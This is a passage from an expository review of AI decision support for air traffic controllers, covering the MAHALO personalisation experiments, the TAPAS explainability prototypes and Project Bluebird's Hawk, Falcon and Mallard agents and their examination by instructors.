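| Right 10 degrees | 5 degrees | 4.9 nm |
| Left 15 degrees | 30 degrees | 7.4 nm |

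The prediction with the largest error is safe, but one of the two that are off by 5 degrees leaves a conflict. Guleria's models missed the heading by slightly more than 5 degrees on average. Van Rooijen's ranges do not show the difference, because turns of 10 and 20 degrees can both fall in the range from 10 to 45.

The penalty that Tran and colleagues used combines safety and resemblance to the controller's decisions in a single number. They write that an unsafe suggestion would score at least 1,000, well above the 100 they treat as a good result. But the separation term in their formula falls smoothly to zero as the gap between aircraft widens towards the minimum, so an unsafe suggestion that left 4.8 nm between two aircraft could still score below 100. It would be clearer to report how many suggestions lose separation, and by how much, separately from how closely they match the controller.

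### Repairing unsafe predictions

A designer can also check each prediction before the controller sees it. If a predicted path would lose separation, Guleria's program moves the turning point half a nautical mile farther out and recalculates the path, repeating this until the aircraft are far enough apart. This keeps the controller's general plan and changes only the size of the detour, which makes sense given Westin's finding that people repeat their broad choices more reliably than their exact headings. But the published procedure checks only the other aircraft in the conflict, so the longer detour could bring the aircraft too close to a third.

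*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a more recent design, an agent meant to combine a model-based safety assessment with decision logic that people can interpret. The agent does not model an individual controller, and the work so far concerns simplified scenarios. But its explicit safety assessment addresses the main weakness of pure imitation, which is that a model can copy a controller closely without any measure of whether the result is safe.

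Westin's proposed system, which would predict its user's usual solution but sometimes suggest a different one, would also need a personal model. *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control*, which sets out the plan for the MAHALO project, proposes combining supervised and reinforcement learning in such a system. The system could then explain why it was suggesting a different solution.

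## The MAHALO experiment: personal, group and optimised advice

The MAHALO researchers built a prototype that combined supervised and reinforcement learning, but they developed the personal, group and optimised advice for their main experiment separately. Working controllers in Italy and Sweden received all three kinds of advice on the same conflicts. Optimised advice did best in one Italian conflict, while personal advice did well in Sweden. This difference probably had more to do with the particular manoeuvres the models generated than with the two countries.

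MAHALO stands for Modern ATM (air traffic management) via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation. It was a SESAR project, like MUFASA, and several researchers worked on both. They also wanted to know whether controllers respond better to advice when the system explains it.

### The pre-test and the main test

Westin and colleagues report 34 participants, with average experience of about 21 years in the Italian group and 17 in the Swedish group. They discarded faulty data from two people and analysed the results of 18 Italians and 14 Swedes.

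Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. A scenario lasted two and a half minutes at twice real speed and showed a sector about 100 nm across with up to 22 aircraft. Two of the aircraft were at the same level and on an exact collision course. The conflict geometry in MUFASA had favoured one solution, so the researchers chose a CPA of zero to avoid this. They also rotated the scenarios to disguise the repetitions. Controllers could turn aircraft or change their level, and sent instructions by data link.

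The same controllers returned four to six weeks later for the main test, which used only two of the six conflicts. In one the paths crossed at 68 degrees, and in the other at 134 degrees, which is closer to head-on. A program now did the routine work, such as handing aircraft over to the next sector, and the controller supervised it and responded to its advice. Each controller met each conflict nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays:

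- an arrow showing the advised heading
- the arrow and a solution space diagram
- the arrow, the diagram and a text explaining the solution, including its target CPA.

All the controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees or change the manoeuvre. Only the Swedish controllers could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead of the one the system had selected. An Italian controller who would normally have moved the other aircraft could express this only in the ratings.

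After each response, the simulator paused while the controller rated how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it. The researchers also recorded workload, response time and the change in separation, which is the difference between the advice's target CPA and the CPA that the controller's final instruction produced.

### How the researchers made the advice

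For the personal advice, the researchers planned to train a convolutional network on each controller's decisions, as van Rooijen had done. The network chose among 16 ranges of heading change, most of them five degrees wide. But 36 solutions per person, spread over six conflicts, were too few for the networks to learn reliably. Instead, they looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict and based the personal advice on those patterns.

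Six solutions are weak evidence of a habit. Someone who chose between the two aircraft by tossing a coin would have a 69 percent chance of picking the same one at least four times out of six. A few controllers solved a conflict almost identically every time, for instance by always turning the same aircraft right to pass behind the other with a similar gap. Most varied the aircraft, the direction and the separation.

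The published accounts of the personal advice also differ. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an abstract Bonelli, Borst and colleagues wrote between the two simulations, described it as an exact replay of the controller's own solution, disguised as in MUFASA. If some of the advice was a replay, it matched something the controller had once done, which may not have been what they usually did.

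For the group advice, the researchers trained one network on everybody's solutions. The Italian model learned from 720 solutions, 36 from each of 20 controllers. The Swedish model learned from 1,296, because the researchers added the Swedish solutions to the Italian ones. About 56 percent of the examples behind the Swedish group advice therefore came from Italians. EUROCONTROL's earlier work on CORA had found that controllers in Lisbon and Malmö, where the Swedish simulation took place, had different preferences. If Italian and Swedish controllers also differ, the Swedes received group advice that did not represent them.

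The optimised advice came from an existing algorithm, the modified voltage potential method. It treats aircraft like electric charges, repelled by each other and attracted to their destinations. A reinforcement-learning agent adjusted the algorithm's main settings, namely how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to act. The agent's score penalised losses of separation and deviations from the planned path.

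The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each choice in each situation and corrects it after every trial:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value available next − old value)

This resembles the delta rule that Strickland and colleagues used to model how people learn an aid's reliability. The extra term, weighted by γ, credits a choice for the later rewards it makes possible. In an invented example with α = 0.1, a setting has a value of −10 and a trial ends with a reward of −4. The setting's value rises to −9.4, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to favour it.

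The agent had different settings to choose from in the two simulations, and its advice was very different. In Italy it aimed for 6.6 nm in the 68-degree conflict and 7.7 nm in the other, and 20 seconds into the scenario it advised a turn of about 15 degrees. In Sweden it aimed for 10.7 and 10.5 nm and gave its advice after 96 to 114 seconds.

In the earlier worked conflict, aircraft A needs to turn about 14 degrees to produce a CPA of 7 nm if it turns five minutes before the meeting. Waiting another minute and a half and aiming for 10.5 nm more than doubles the turn, to about 31 degrees.

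The Swedish advice was designed to keep aircraft about twice the separation minimum apart, although a perfect optimiser using that score would leave hardly any margin above the minimum. "Optimised" therefore describes how the researchers produced the advice and does not guarantee that it was the best available. The optimised condition also had only four manoeuvres, one for each conflict in each country, so the experiment tested controllers' reactions to those four, which may not be typical of optimised advice.

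Every advisory recommended a turn. Controllers who would normally have changed an aircraft's level could still do so in response, but the personal advisories could not match that preference.

### Results from the four conflicts

The table shows which kinds of advice received significantly higher agreement ratings and which ones controllers generally accepted without changing them.

| Conflict | Agreement | Generally accepted unchanged |
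|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised above group | Personal |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group above optimised | Personal and group |

In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers generally nudged the personal and group advice before accepting it. A nudge still counts as acceptance, so the difference is mostly in how much fine-tuning the advice needed. In MUFASA, controllers had only "accept" and "reject" buttons, and Westin and colleagues give no acceptance percentages that allow a direct comparison.

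The changes in separation give a clearer picture of the conflict between the two countries. These are the averages for the 68-degree conflict.

| | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 nm | 1.52 nm | 0.54 nm |
| Sweden | 0.70 nm | 1.45 nm | 2.02 nm |

The Italian controllers changed the optimised advice significantly less than the personal or group advice. The Swedish controllers, on average, changed it more. The kind of advice had a significant overall effect in the Swedish data (p = 0.046), but no two kinds differed significantly in pairwise comparisons. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, controllers changed the optimised advice significantly more than the other two kinds.

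Controllers' agreement with the advice did not always match their behaviour. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, they agreed with the optimised advice about as much as with the personal advice, yet they changed the separation in the optimised advice by 2 nm on average. They may have liked the general plan but not the amount of separation.

There were few other differences. The Swedes responded faster to personal than to group advice in the 68-degree conflict. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, workload ratings rose as the advice became less personal, but the largest difference, between personal and optimised advice, was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

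### Does the separation margin explain the difference?

Westin and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the target CPA. Controllers differed in how much separation they normally left, and those whose usual margin was close to the optimised advice's target liked that advice most.

To test this, the researchers compared each controller's average separation in the pre-test with the target of the optimised advice. They then split each sample into the half closer to the target and the half farther from it. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, when the text was on the screen, the median change to the separation of the optimised advice was zero in the closer half and 2.57 nm in the farther half. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, both halves reduced the separation, the closer half by 1.05 nm and the farther half by 3.24 nm.

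The researchers measured seven responses with three displays in four conflicts, giving 84 comparisons between the halves. If usual margins made no difference, about four would be significant by chance. The paper reports 11 significant differences, ten of which favour the explanation. Several of the measures overlap, so the ten results are not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to account for them.

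The split was crude because two controllers with nearly the same habit could end up in different halves. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the closer half deviated from the target by less than 1.0 nm and the farther half by more than 1.1 nm.

The Italian 68-degree conflict fits the explanation less well. The optimised advice aimed for 6.6 nm, and the farther half's usual separation differed from that by more than 2.5 nm. They must normally have left more than 9.1 nm, because an average below 4.1 nm would be a loss of separation. If these nine people had restored their usual margin, the average change across all 18 would have been at least 1.25 nm, but it was only 0.54 nm. When the display showed only an arrow, the farther half even agreed with the advice significantly more than the closer half did.

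Timing could explain this exception. The Italian advice arrived early, when a small turn was enough and controllers may not yet have had their own plan. The five experienced Swedish controllers in Westin's earlier study also received early advice and accepted almost all of it. In MAHALO's Swedish simulation, the optimised advice came later than most of the personal advice, when many controllers had probably already decided what to do. The project's recommendations, in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), include giving advice before the controller has decided.

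The target CPA, the timing and the size of the turn all changed between the two simulations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by showing the same controllers advice with narrow and wide margins, each both early and later in the conflict.

### Why an explanation can reduce acceptance

The researchers expected controllers to respond better when the display showed more information. They found no significant main effect of transparency, and the data trended in the opposite direction, with acceptance and agreement sometimes highest when controllers saw only the arrow.

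Westin and colleagues suggest that the added information made it easier for controllers to notice when the advice didn't match their preferences. For example, a controller who likes to leave 10 nm may find an arrow advising "turn A right 15 degrees" reasonable. If a text adds that the target CPA is 7.4 nm, the controller can see that the gap is smaller than they like and may increase the turn to 20 degrees, which gives 9.8 nm.

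If this is right, a drop in acceptance can mean that the explanation worked. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a project summary on the European Union's research website, describes a thought experiment in which automation gives poor advice, so greater transparency should make controllers agree with it less. The average acceptance rate is a poor measure of an explanation's value, because a good explanation would raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of bad advice.

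Comparing closer and farther controllers gives some support to this account. As the display showed more, the closer half generally responded to optimised advice at least as well as before, while the farther half tended to respond worse. The Swedish 134-degree conflict was an exception.

The result from the Italian 134-degree conflict fits less well. As the display showed more, agreement rose for group advice but fell for optimised and personal advice (interaction p = 0.011). If personal advice matched the controller's usual margin, showing more should have been least likely to lower agreement with it. Perhaps it matched poorly, and the text made this obvious.

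There was also little misunderstanding for the displays to correct. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, when controllers saw only an arrow, the middle half of their ratings for understanding personal and optimised advice lay between 5 and 6 out of 6. Each conflict involved only two aircraft, so experienced controllers could probably work out the purpose of a turn without help. Each controller also received advice on the same conflict nine times, so someone who had already read the text may have remembered it when only the arrow appeared. With 14 or 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

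The content of the text may matter as much as the amount of information. A target CPA shows what the advice is meant to achieve, but not why the system recommends it over the controller's own solution. Westin and colleagues see a comparison of the two solutions as the next step.

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) later asked eight licensed controllers when they would want an explanation. The controllers imagined working a busy sector with an AI system that proposed solutions. All eight said they would accept advice that matched their own view, and seven said they would not need an explanation for it. If they disagreed with the advice, half would want an explanation. The others would not or were undecided, and one commented, "mostly if I reject, I don't need explanation". Six would want to know why if the system gave different advice for two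 conflicts that looked alike.

These answers suggest that explanations should be available on request instead of appearing with every advisory. Several controllers proposed this, including one who wanted a "Why?" button. However, the controllers were describing an imagined system, and only three of the eight were qualified for area control, which covers en-route traffic.

Another SESAR project, ARTIMATION, obtained a similar result with different displays. Its 21 participants (11 professional controllers and 10 students) saw a bare solution, a heat map of good and bad alternatives, or a storyboard that explained the solution step by step. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers preferred the bare solution.

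### Does personalisation help?

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with, but their data only partly support this. Personal advice never received significantly more agreement than both alternatives in the same conflict. It received more than group advice in one of the four conflicts, in Sweden, where more than half of the group model's examples were Italian. It received more agreement than optimised advice in one conflict and less in another. CORDIS more accurately reports an effect of personalisation that was "not in a uniform direction".

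A supporter of personalisation could reply that the personal advice was not personal enough. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice, and the difference was significant when they saw only the arrow. If conformance means that advice appears to match the controller's own solution, the optimised advice was more conformal, and controllers preferred it. On this reading, the Italian result supports conformance, but the researchers' personal advice failed to achieve it.

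One weakness of this defence is that controllers rated similarity and agreement during the same pause, just after deciding what to do. Someone who likes a solution may be quick to say that they would have done the same, so the two ratings may partly measure the same reaction. The defence is also little help to a designer, because even after each controller had spent about three hours on the pre-test, the resulting advice could still seem less familiar to them than the output of an algorithm that had no information about them.

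The experiment could also have hidden a real benefit of personal advice, because some controllers' personal advice was close to the group or optimised advice, leaving little difference for them to react to. The researchers did not report a separate analysis of the most consistent controllers, who would provide the fairest test of personal advice.

The project's results do not fully support its guidelines. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend personalised applications where a safety assessment allows them, and state that group advice does not further improve acceptance or agreement. But in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, group advice was as popular as personal advice and clearly more popular than optimised advice. They also conclude that the greatest benefits came from highly personalised advice with little transparency, which they call "Confusing AI" because the system does the right thing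 but the user does not understand why. The results from the Italian 68-degree conflict contradict this, since controllers who saw only the arrow tended to favour the optimised advice.

Other recommendations are more cautious. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that copying a controller could make the whole system less efficient, and want designers to check personalised advice against the usual performance targets. An advisory system should look for the best solution and adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate. If its solution goes against those preferences, it should be able to explain why the solution is better.

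The researchers later merged these guidelines with lessons from ARTIMATION and presented them to experts at EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) contains the revised list, which omits the statement about group advice and recommends transparency for tasks without time pressure, such as planning.

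Fitting the advice to one person may also restrict how that person works. All of MAHALO's advisories moved a single aircraft, but some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. CORDIS notes that an advisory can steer controllers towards its approach, and that comparing it with their own plan adds work. Personal advice could reduce this work, but only for controllers whose preferred solution the system can propose.

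### Trust and unsafe advice

MAHALO's research question mentions trust, but the seven measures in the 2022 paper do not include a trust scale. Bonelli and colleagues describe a 13-item questionnaire, given after the session, that covered trust and perceived safety, among other things. Neither the 2022 paper nor the guidelines report trust scores from it. Controllers filled in the questionnaire after experiencing all three kinds of advice, mixed within runs, so their answers would probably be of little use for determining which kind they trusted most.

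The researchers did not report a test of unsafe advice either, so the results cannot show whether personal advice makes people less likely to notice a mistake. This is a serious gap because seven of the eight controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted no explanation for advice they agreed with. They might never question advice that repeated their own mistakes.

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, warns that a system designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive and lead to dangerous decisions. It adds that researchers have not widely considered this problem in air traffic control.

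The text display might not protect controllers from a bad prediction, because it shows the separation the system is aiming for, which the aircraft may not achieve. If the wind forecast was wrong and a turn would leave only 4 nm, the text could still show a target of 8 nm and reassure the controller. MAHALO's simulator included a tool for checking the separation between two aircraft, and a useful experiment would record whether controllers use such a tool less when the advice looks familiar.

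Eye movements could provide similar evidence by showing whether controllers looked at both aircraft before accepting the advice. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) reports that the team recorded eye movements in Malmö, but the 2022 paper does not use the recordings.

### Letting controllers set the margin

Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise between personal and optimised advice. The system would calculate an efficient solution, but each controller could adjust some of its settings. The separation margin seemed the most promising setting to try. Cocchioni and colleagues add that controllers should be able to choose only within a certain range.

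The table shows what such a setting would do in the example conflict. Aircraft A turns right five minutes before the aircraft would meet and turns back towards its route halfway along an 80 nm stretch.

| Controller's margin | Turn | Extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 nm | 12 degrees | 1.8 nm |
| 8 nm | 16 degrees | 3.3 nm |
| 10 nm | 20 degrees | 5.3 nm |

Choosing 10 nm instead of 6 adds 3.5 nm, or about 26 seconds of flight. An airline or a manager could judge whether that is acceptable, which would be much harder with a neural network that had learned a controller's entire style.

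A margin also takes far less data to learn than a style. The controller can enter it, or the system can estimate it from past conflicts. If a controller's separation varies between conflicts with a standard deviation of 2 nm, the average has a standard error of 0.8 nm over six conflicts and about 0.3 nm over all 36 pre-test conflicts. This assumes that the controller wants the same margin in every kind of conflict. Choices such as "move the aircraft from the left" are harder to pool because they depend more on the geometry.

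The proposal still needs testing, since no controller in MAHALO could set a margin in advance. Most of them varied the separation they left, and many accepted a much smaller separation than usual in the Italian 68-degree conflict, so a fixed setting could sometimes make the advice worse. It would also leave out other preferences, such as the choice of aircraft, which according to the guidelines seemed important to some controllers but not to others.

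A preference measured in a simulator may not carry over to live traffic either. MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* describes a simulator that could reproduce detailed winds and delays in pilots' responses, but the team did not use all of its features. If they left out the winds and delays, a narrow margin was safer in the experiment than it would be in live traffic. The lower limit of the range would have to allow for both, because a target of 5.1 nm would leave almost no room for them.

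Guleria and colleagues have since tried another compromise, which *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes. Their program generates several solutions between the controller's usual one and the fastest one. It scores each for conformance and efficiency, then combines the scores:

total = w × conformance + (1 − w) × efficiency

The weight w determines how much the controller's habits count. In an invented example, the usual solution scores 1.0 for conformance and 0.4 for efficiency, the fastest scores 0.3 and 1.0, and a compromise scores 0.8 on both. With w = 0.5 the totals are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80, so the program proposes the compromise. With w = 0.9 it proposes the usual solution.

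Controllers in that study liked the fully personal advice best, the balanced advice almost as much, and the purely optimised advice less. If the result holds, designers could gain some efficiency with balanced advice and lose little acceptance. The result also agrees better with MAHALO's Swedish results than with those for the Italian 68-degree conflict, where the optimised advice was the most popular.

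Researchers at Delft have built a planner that could use an adjustable margin, but they have not yet tested it with controllers. The planner, described in *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026), searches for routes with several turning points that avoid all conflicts. Its fastest version takes about three milliseconds per route in a simulated Dutch sector, so a controller could try out alternatives without waiting. The basic planner minimises delay, and an extension weighs delay against separation.

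According to Zou and colleagues, the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced the Lateral Obstacle & Resolution Display in 2024. The display is based on the same idea as the solution space diagram, so each controller decides how far from the forbidden zone to steer aircraft.

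## Project Bluebird and TAPAS: explaining agents to controllers

MAHALO found no significant overall benefit from giving controllers more information about the advice. Two other projects help explain when such information is worth a controller's time. In TAPAS, a European project, Spanish controllers worked with a machine-learning tool for resolving conflicts and cared more about good solutions than about explanations. In Britain, the Project Bluebird team is building software agents that control simulated traffic on their own, and instructors grade them on an examination for trainee controllers.

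### The TAPAS prototypes

TAPAS stands for Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System. The Spanish research centre CRIDA coordinated it within the SESAR programme. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe its two prototypes in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. One helped planners decide a day ahead which flights to delay or keep at lower levels, so that no sector became overloaded. The other helped an en-route controller with conflicts.

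The conflict prototype projected every aircraft's path ten minutes ahead. When it predicted a conflict, a reinforcement-learning program chose an action for each flight: a turn of 10 or 20 degrees, a change of level, a speed change of 7 knots or a shortcut to a later waypoint. The program revised its choices every 30 seconds. A 7-knot change shifts an aircraft's position by only about 1.2 nm in ten minutes, so alone it could solve only marginal conflicts. The researchers trained the program on a year of traffic from Barcelona's en-route sectors and tested it in two of Madrid's.

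The planning prototype used a neural network to choose delays and a decision tree, trained to copy the network's choices, to explain them. The tree could display the factors for and against each delay, but these explanations are reliable only where the tree's choices match the network's.

The conflict prototype had no such component, because the designers expected controllers to have little time. One table listed the predicted conflicts, with the aircraft involved, the time remaining, the separation at the closest point and a red bar for severity. It also showed whether an earlier solution had caused the conflict. A second table ranked the possible clearances (instructions to aircraft) by how likely they were to work. Controllers could see what the program predicted and proposed, but not how it had reached its choice.

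### When controllers wanted explanations

Spanish controllers who knew the Madrid airspace tested the conflict prototype over three days. Someone played the pilots, and no planning controller assisted. In some runs the controller decided what to do with each of the system's proposals, and in others it carried out its own clearances while the controller monitored it.

The controllers understood the display quickly but would have hidden much of it. They mainly wanted the names of the aircraft, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point, the best solution and a reminder of when to send the aircraft back to its planned route. The three-dimensional map added nothing to the radar picture. The controllers preferred one solution, with others available on request, to a ranked list like CORA's.

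The controllers tended to accept clearances they disagreed with if these solved the conflict. This seems to contrast with MUFASA, where controllers rejected 43 percent of the advice that differed from their own solutions. But Valle and colleagues give no acceptance rates, and time pressure may have left the Spanish controllers little choice. Most of them said that more information would not have changed their understanding, because conflicts often left very little time and they could rely on their own experience. Cocchioni and colleagues similarly suggest that in urgent situations, controllers need to know only the separation that the advice aims for.

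The controllers' main complaints were about the solutions themselves, so a better explanation would not have resolved them. They wanted the program to account for how high an aircraft could climb, and to prefer a descent for a flight that was already planning to descend.

The planners had more time but still found some of the explanations excessive. They did not expect to consult the step-by-step account of the calculation at work, although they thought it could help with training and certification. They were already used to an algorithm that assigns delays without explanation, and they trusted it because it solved the overloads. They wanted a summary of each solution's effects on a sector, and assurance that the program did not favour particular airlines or countries. A good record of preventing overloads cannot provide that assurance, because a program could prevent them all while repeatedly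 delaying the same airline.

Valle and colleagues concluded that people want explanations during training but rarely look at them again once they understand the system. Similarly, José Manuel Cordero, the project's coordinator, said in CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* that beyond a certain point "exhaustive explanations don't add value because they are too complex".

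Explanations may become useful again after the event. All eight controllers whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed said they would need an explanation to write a report on a decision, and seven said they would need one to justify it to a supervisor. Six said they would want explanations so they could learn from the system. A designer could therefore store the reasons for each proposal without displaying them while the controller is busy.

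The TAPAS team also made the conflict prototype malfunction while it was carrying out its own clearances. The controllers noticed in every run and solved the remaining conflicts. This looks better than the results from experiments with failing aids, but the researchers reported no detection times or comparison with manual work. The researchers had also expected success because the participants were well trained. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode their skills, which a three-day exercise could not test. TAPAS remained early research, and CORDIS puts it at technology readiness level 1, with some of the work for level 2 complete.

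### Hawk, Falcon and Mallard

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. More than 40 experts work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulation they have built of the airspace that London's en-route centre controls. The simulation combines real flight plans, radar data, weather and procedures with a machine-learning model of how aircraft perform. Researchers use it to develop and test agents, which give clearances to the simulated aircraft without waiting for a person's approval.

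Hawk follows rules that the developers wrote after interviewing experts, studying training materials and discussing practice exercises with instructors. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and the other is meant to shorten their routes and get them to cruising level sooner. Hawk plans only the next clearance, so any pattern an observer may see in successive clearances does not come from a longer-term plan.

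Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels, and searches for paths that are safe, efficient and end at the agreed exit. Its search method, CMA-ES, repeatedly generates random variations on the best plan so far:

candidate = m + σz

Here m is the current central plan, σ sets the size of the variations, and z is a random change to all the waypoints and levels at once. The program scores each candidate, moves m towards the best ones and adjusts the pattern of random changes to favour directions that have produced good candidates. Unlike the models from Delft and Singapore, neither Hawk nor Falcon imitates recorded decisions.

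The two agents also differ in which aircraft they consider when making a decision. Suppose aircraft A is in conflict with B, and B could conflict with a third aircraft, C. When Hawk deals with A, it considers only aircraft that might lose separation with A, in this case B. Falcon follows the chain from B to C and adjusts all three plans together. This can prevent a solution for A and B from creating a problem for C, but a controller who wants to change A's clearance may then need to reconsider the other two. The TAPAS planners had a similar problem with solutions that covered several sectors, because they had to accept or reject each one as a whole.

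*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, from January 2026, describes a third agent, Mallard, meant for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nm to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 nm apart. If two aircraft approach head-on, Mallard can move each into the lane to its right. If each then stays within 1 nm of its lane, they remain at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 nm apart. However, the navigation standard requires aircraft to be within 1 nm for only 95 percent of the flight time.

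Before Mallard gives a clearance, it simulates the sector up to an hour ahead. It allows for changes in wind and slow responses from pilots, and checks what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes. If it finds a conflict, it tries solutions from a ranked list that experts helped compile, simulating the whole sector again after each change. It may have to solve up to three conflicts in succession, so with five solutions to try for each, the worst case would be 155 revised plans (5 + 25 + 125). Mallard uses the first complete plan that passes every check, even if a better one exists. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

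The order of the list determines Mallard's style of resolving conflicts. For level aircraft meeting head-on, it tries a sideways move first, then a descent, then a climb. NASA's 1990s tool offered turns only as a last resort. Mallard's developers hope to record where controllers would choose differently and revise the list accordingly. In early walkthroughs, controllers said Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own reasoning.

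Mallard's designers also separate explanations for training from those for live work. The training display lets a controller replay how Mallard classified a conflict and chose a solution. The working display shows only planned paths, alerts and clearances ready to issue, with the reasons available on request. This fits what the TAPAS controllers wanted, but the researchers have not yet tested either display in an experiment with controllers or put Mallard through the full trainee assessment.

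### An examination for agents

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, argue that research on automated control has progressed slowly partly because academics simplify the job too much. They therefore adapted the examination that ends NATS's first practical course. The five-month course includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway, and its requirements come from UK regulations.

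The agents can practise on versions of those exercises, but the examination exercises are held back. Each agent controls traffic in three of them, for half an hour each. An instructor watches and grades safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale, giving written reasons. A separate assessor reads all the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. It must be satisfactory in all four. Human trainees are also graded on communication and on "human factors" such as resilience after a mistake, but the agents are not.

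To pass on safety, an agent has to ensure separation as well as maintain the separation minimum. Ensuring separation means giving clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if the agent gave no further instructions. Suppose aircraft A needs to climb through the level of aircraft B, which is crossing above it. A controller could clear A all the way up and plan to stop the climb if the gap looked too small. If the radio then failed, A would keep climbing. Clearing A first to a level 1,000 feet below B removes this danger, because A will level off there without another instruction.

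The table shows the assessor's verdict in each area, with "pass" for satisfactory work and "fail" for the rest.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety, although neither allowed a loss of separation. Counting only such losses would have missed these failures. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. The comments on Hawk listed six such situations and one unsafe clearance.

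Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed requirement of the search. The instructors found its technique less recognisable because it chose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable methods. Richard Cannon of NATS said in *Exploring the potential of AI*, from CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, that the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the examination. This was probably Falcon, as Hawk plans only one clearance at a time. Cannon attributed the limit to processing power and considered the design sound. Faster computers could help an agent plan further ahead, but an optimiser will reliably produce fail-safe clearances only if its score or constraints require them.

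In the first round, the assessor's written comments noted that aircraft had missed their exit levels and that Hawk's plans did not always account for the wider traffic. In response, the developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level. But both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises. If so, some of the improvement may have come from fixing problems specific to those exercises, and a new set would be a better test.

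### How far instructors agree

An examination that depends on judgement is useful only if different instructors give similar grades. To check this, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one. The average rank correlation between two instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Kendall's W, another measure of agreement, was 0.64. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people.

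The agreement is well above chance but leaves room for one instructor to be unusually strict or lenient. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of k instructors' grades would be if a single instructor's reliability is r:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Using 0.59 for r gives 0.81 for three instructors and 0.91 for seven. In the actual assessment, one instructor watched each run. The assessor's review of the written evidence should catch some inconsistent grades, but small differences between agents would be easier to trust if several instructors graded each run.

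### Professional competence as a standard

The examination provides another answer to whose habits a system should follow. A solution has to meet a professional standard, and several solutions may do so. The examiner does not ask whether a solution resembles what one controller usually does, what most controllers do or what a computer finds most efficient.

In the worked conflict between A and B, suppose nine out of ten controllers turn A right by 11 degrees five minutes before the aircraft would meet, leaving a gap of 5.4 nm. A personal model would copy this turn for most of them, and a group model would recommend it to everyone. An optimiser that penalised only detours and losses of separation would choose a very similar turn. An examiner could still mark it down, because a change in wind could use up the 0.4 nm margin above the 5 nm minimum. A larger right turn, a left turn or a change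 of level might all pass if the controller carried them out well.

This standard therefore avoids penalising a system for choosing a different but equally safe solution, which can happen when imitators are scored. It also leaves room for personalised advice, since a system could first discard solutions that an examiner would fail, then recommend whichever of the others best suits its user. But designers would need to turn the examiner's judgement into checks a computer can run during live work. Carvell and colleagues are trying to develop numerical measures of good controlling for this purpose, and test them against experts' opinions.

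A possible objection is that examiners reward familiar methods. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's higher marks for technique partly to its expert-written rules, which produce solutions that instructors recognise. A safe but unusual method could lose marks only because nobody teaches it. Professional standards can thus discourage new methods, much as strategic conformance can. But recognisable methods make handovers easier.

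Controlling traffic well is also different from advising controllers well. The agents took the examination alone, so their grades do not show whether controllers would understand their proposals or notice a bad one. Even a full pass would cover only the basics, and human trainees need further training before they can control live traffic.

### Controllers watch the agents

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. Coloured circles marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a selected flight. For Falcon, lines also showed the planned paths. A list at the side showed recent clearances from either agent.

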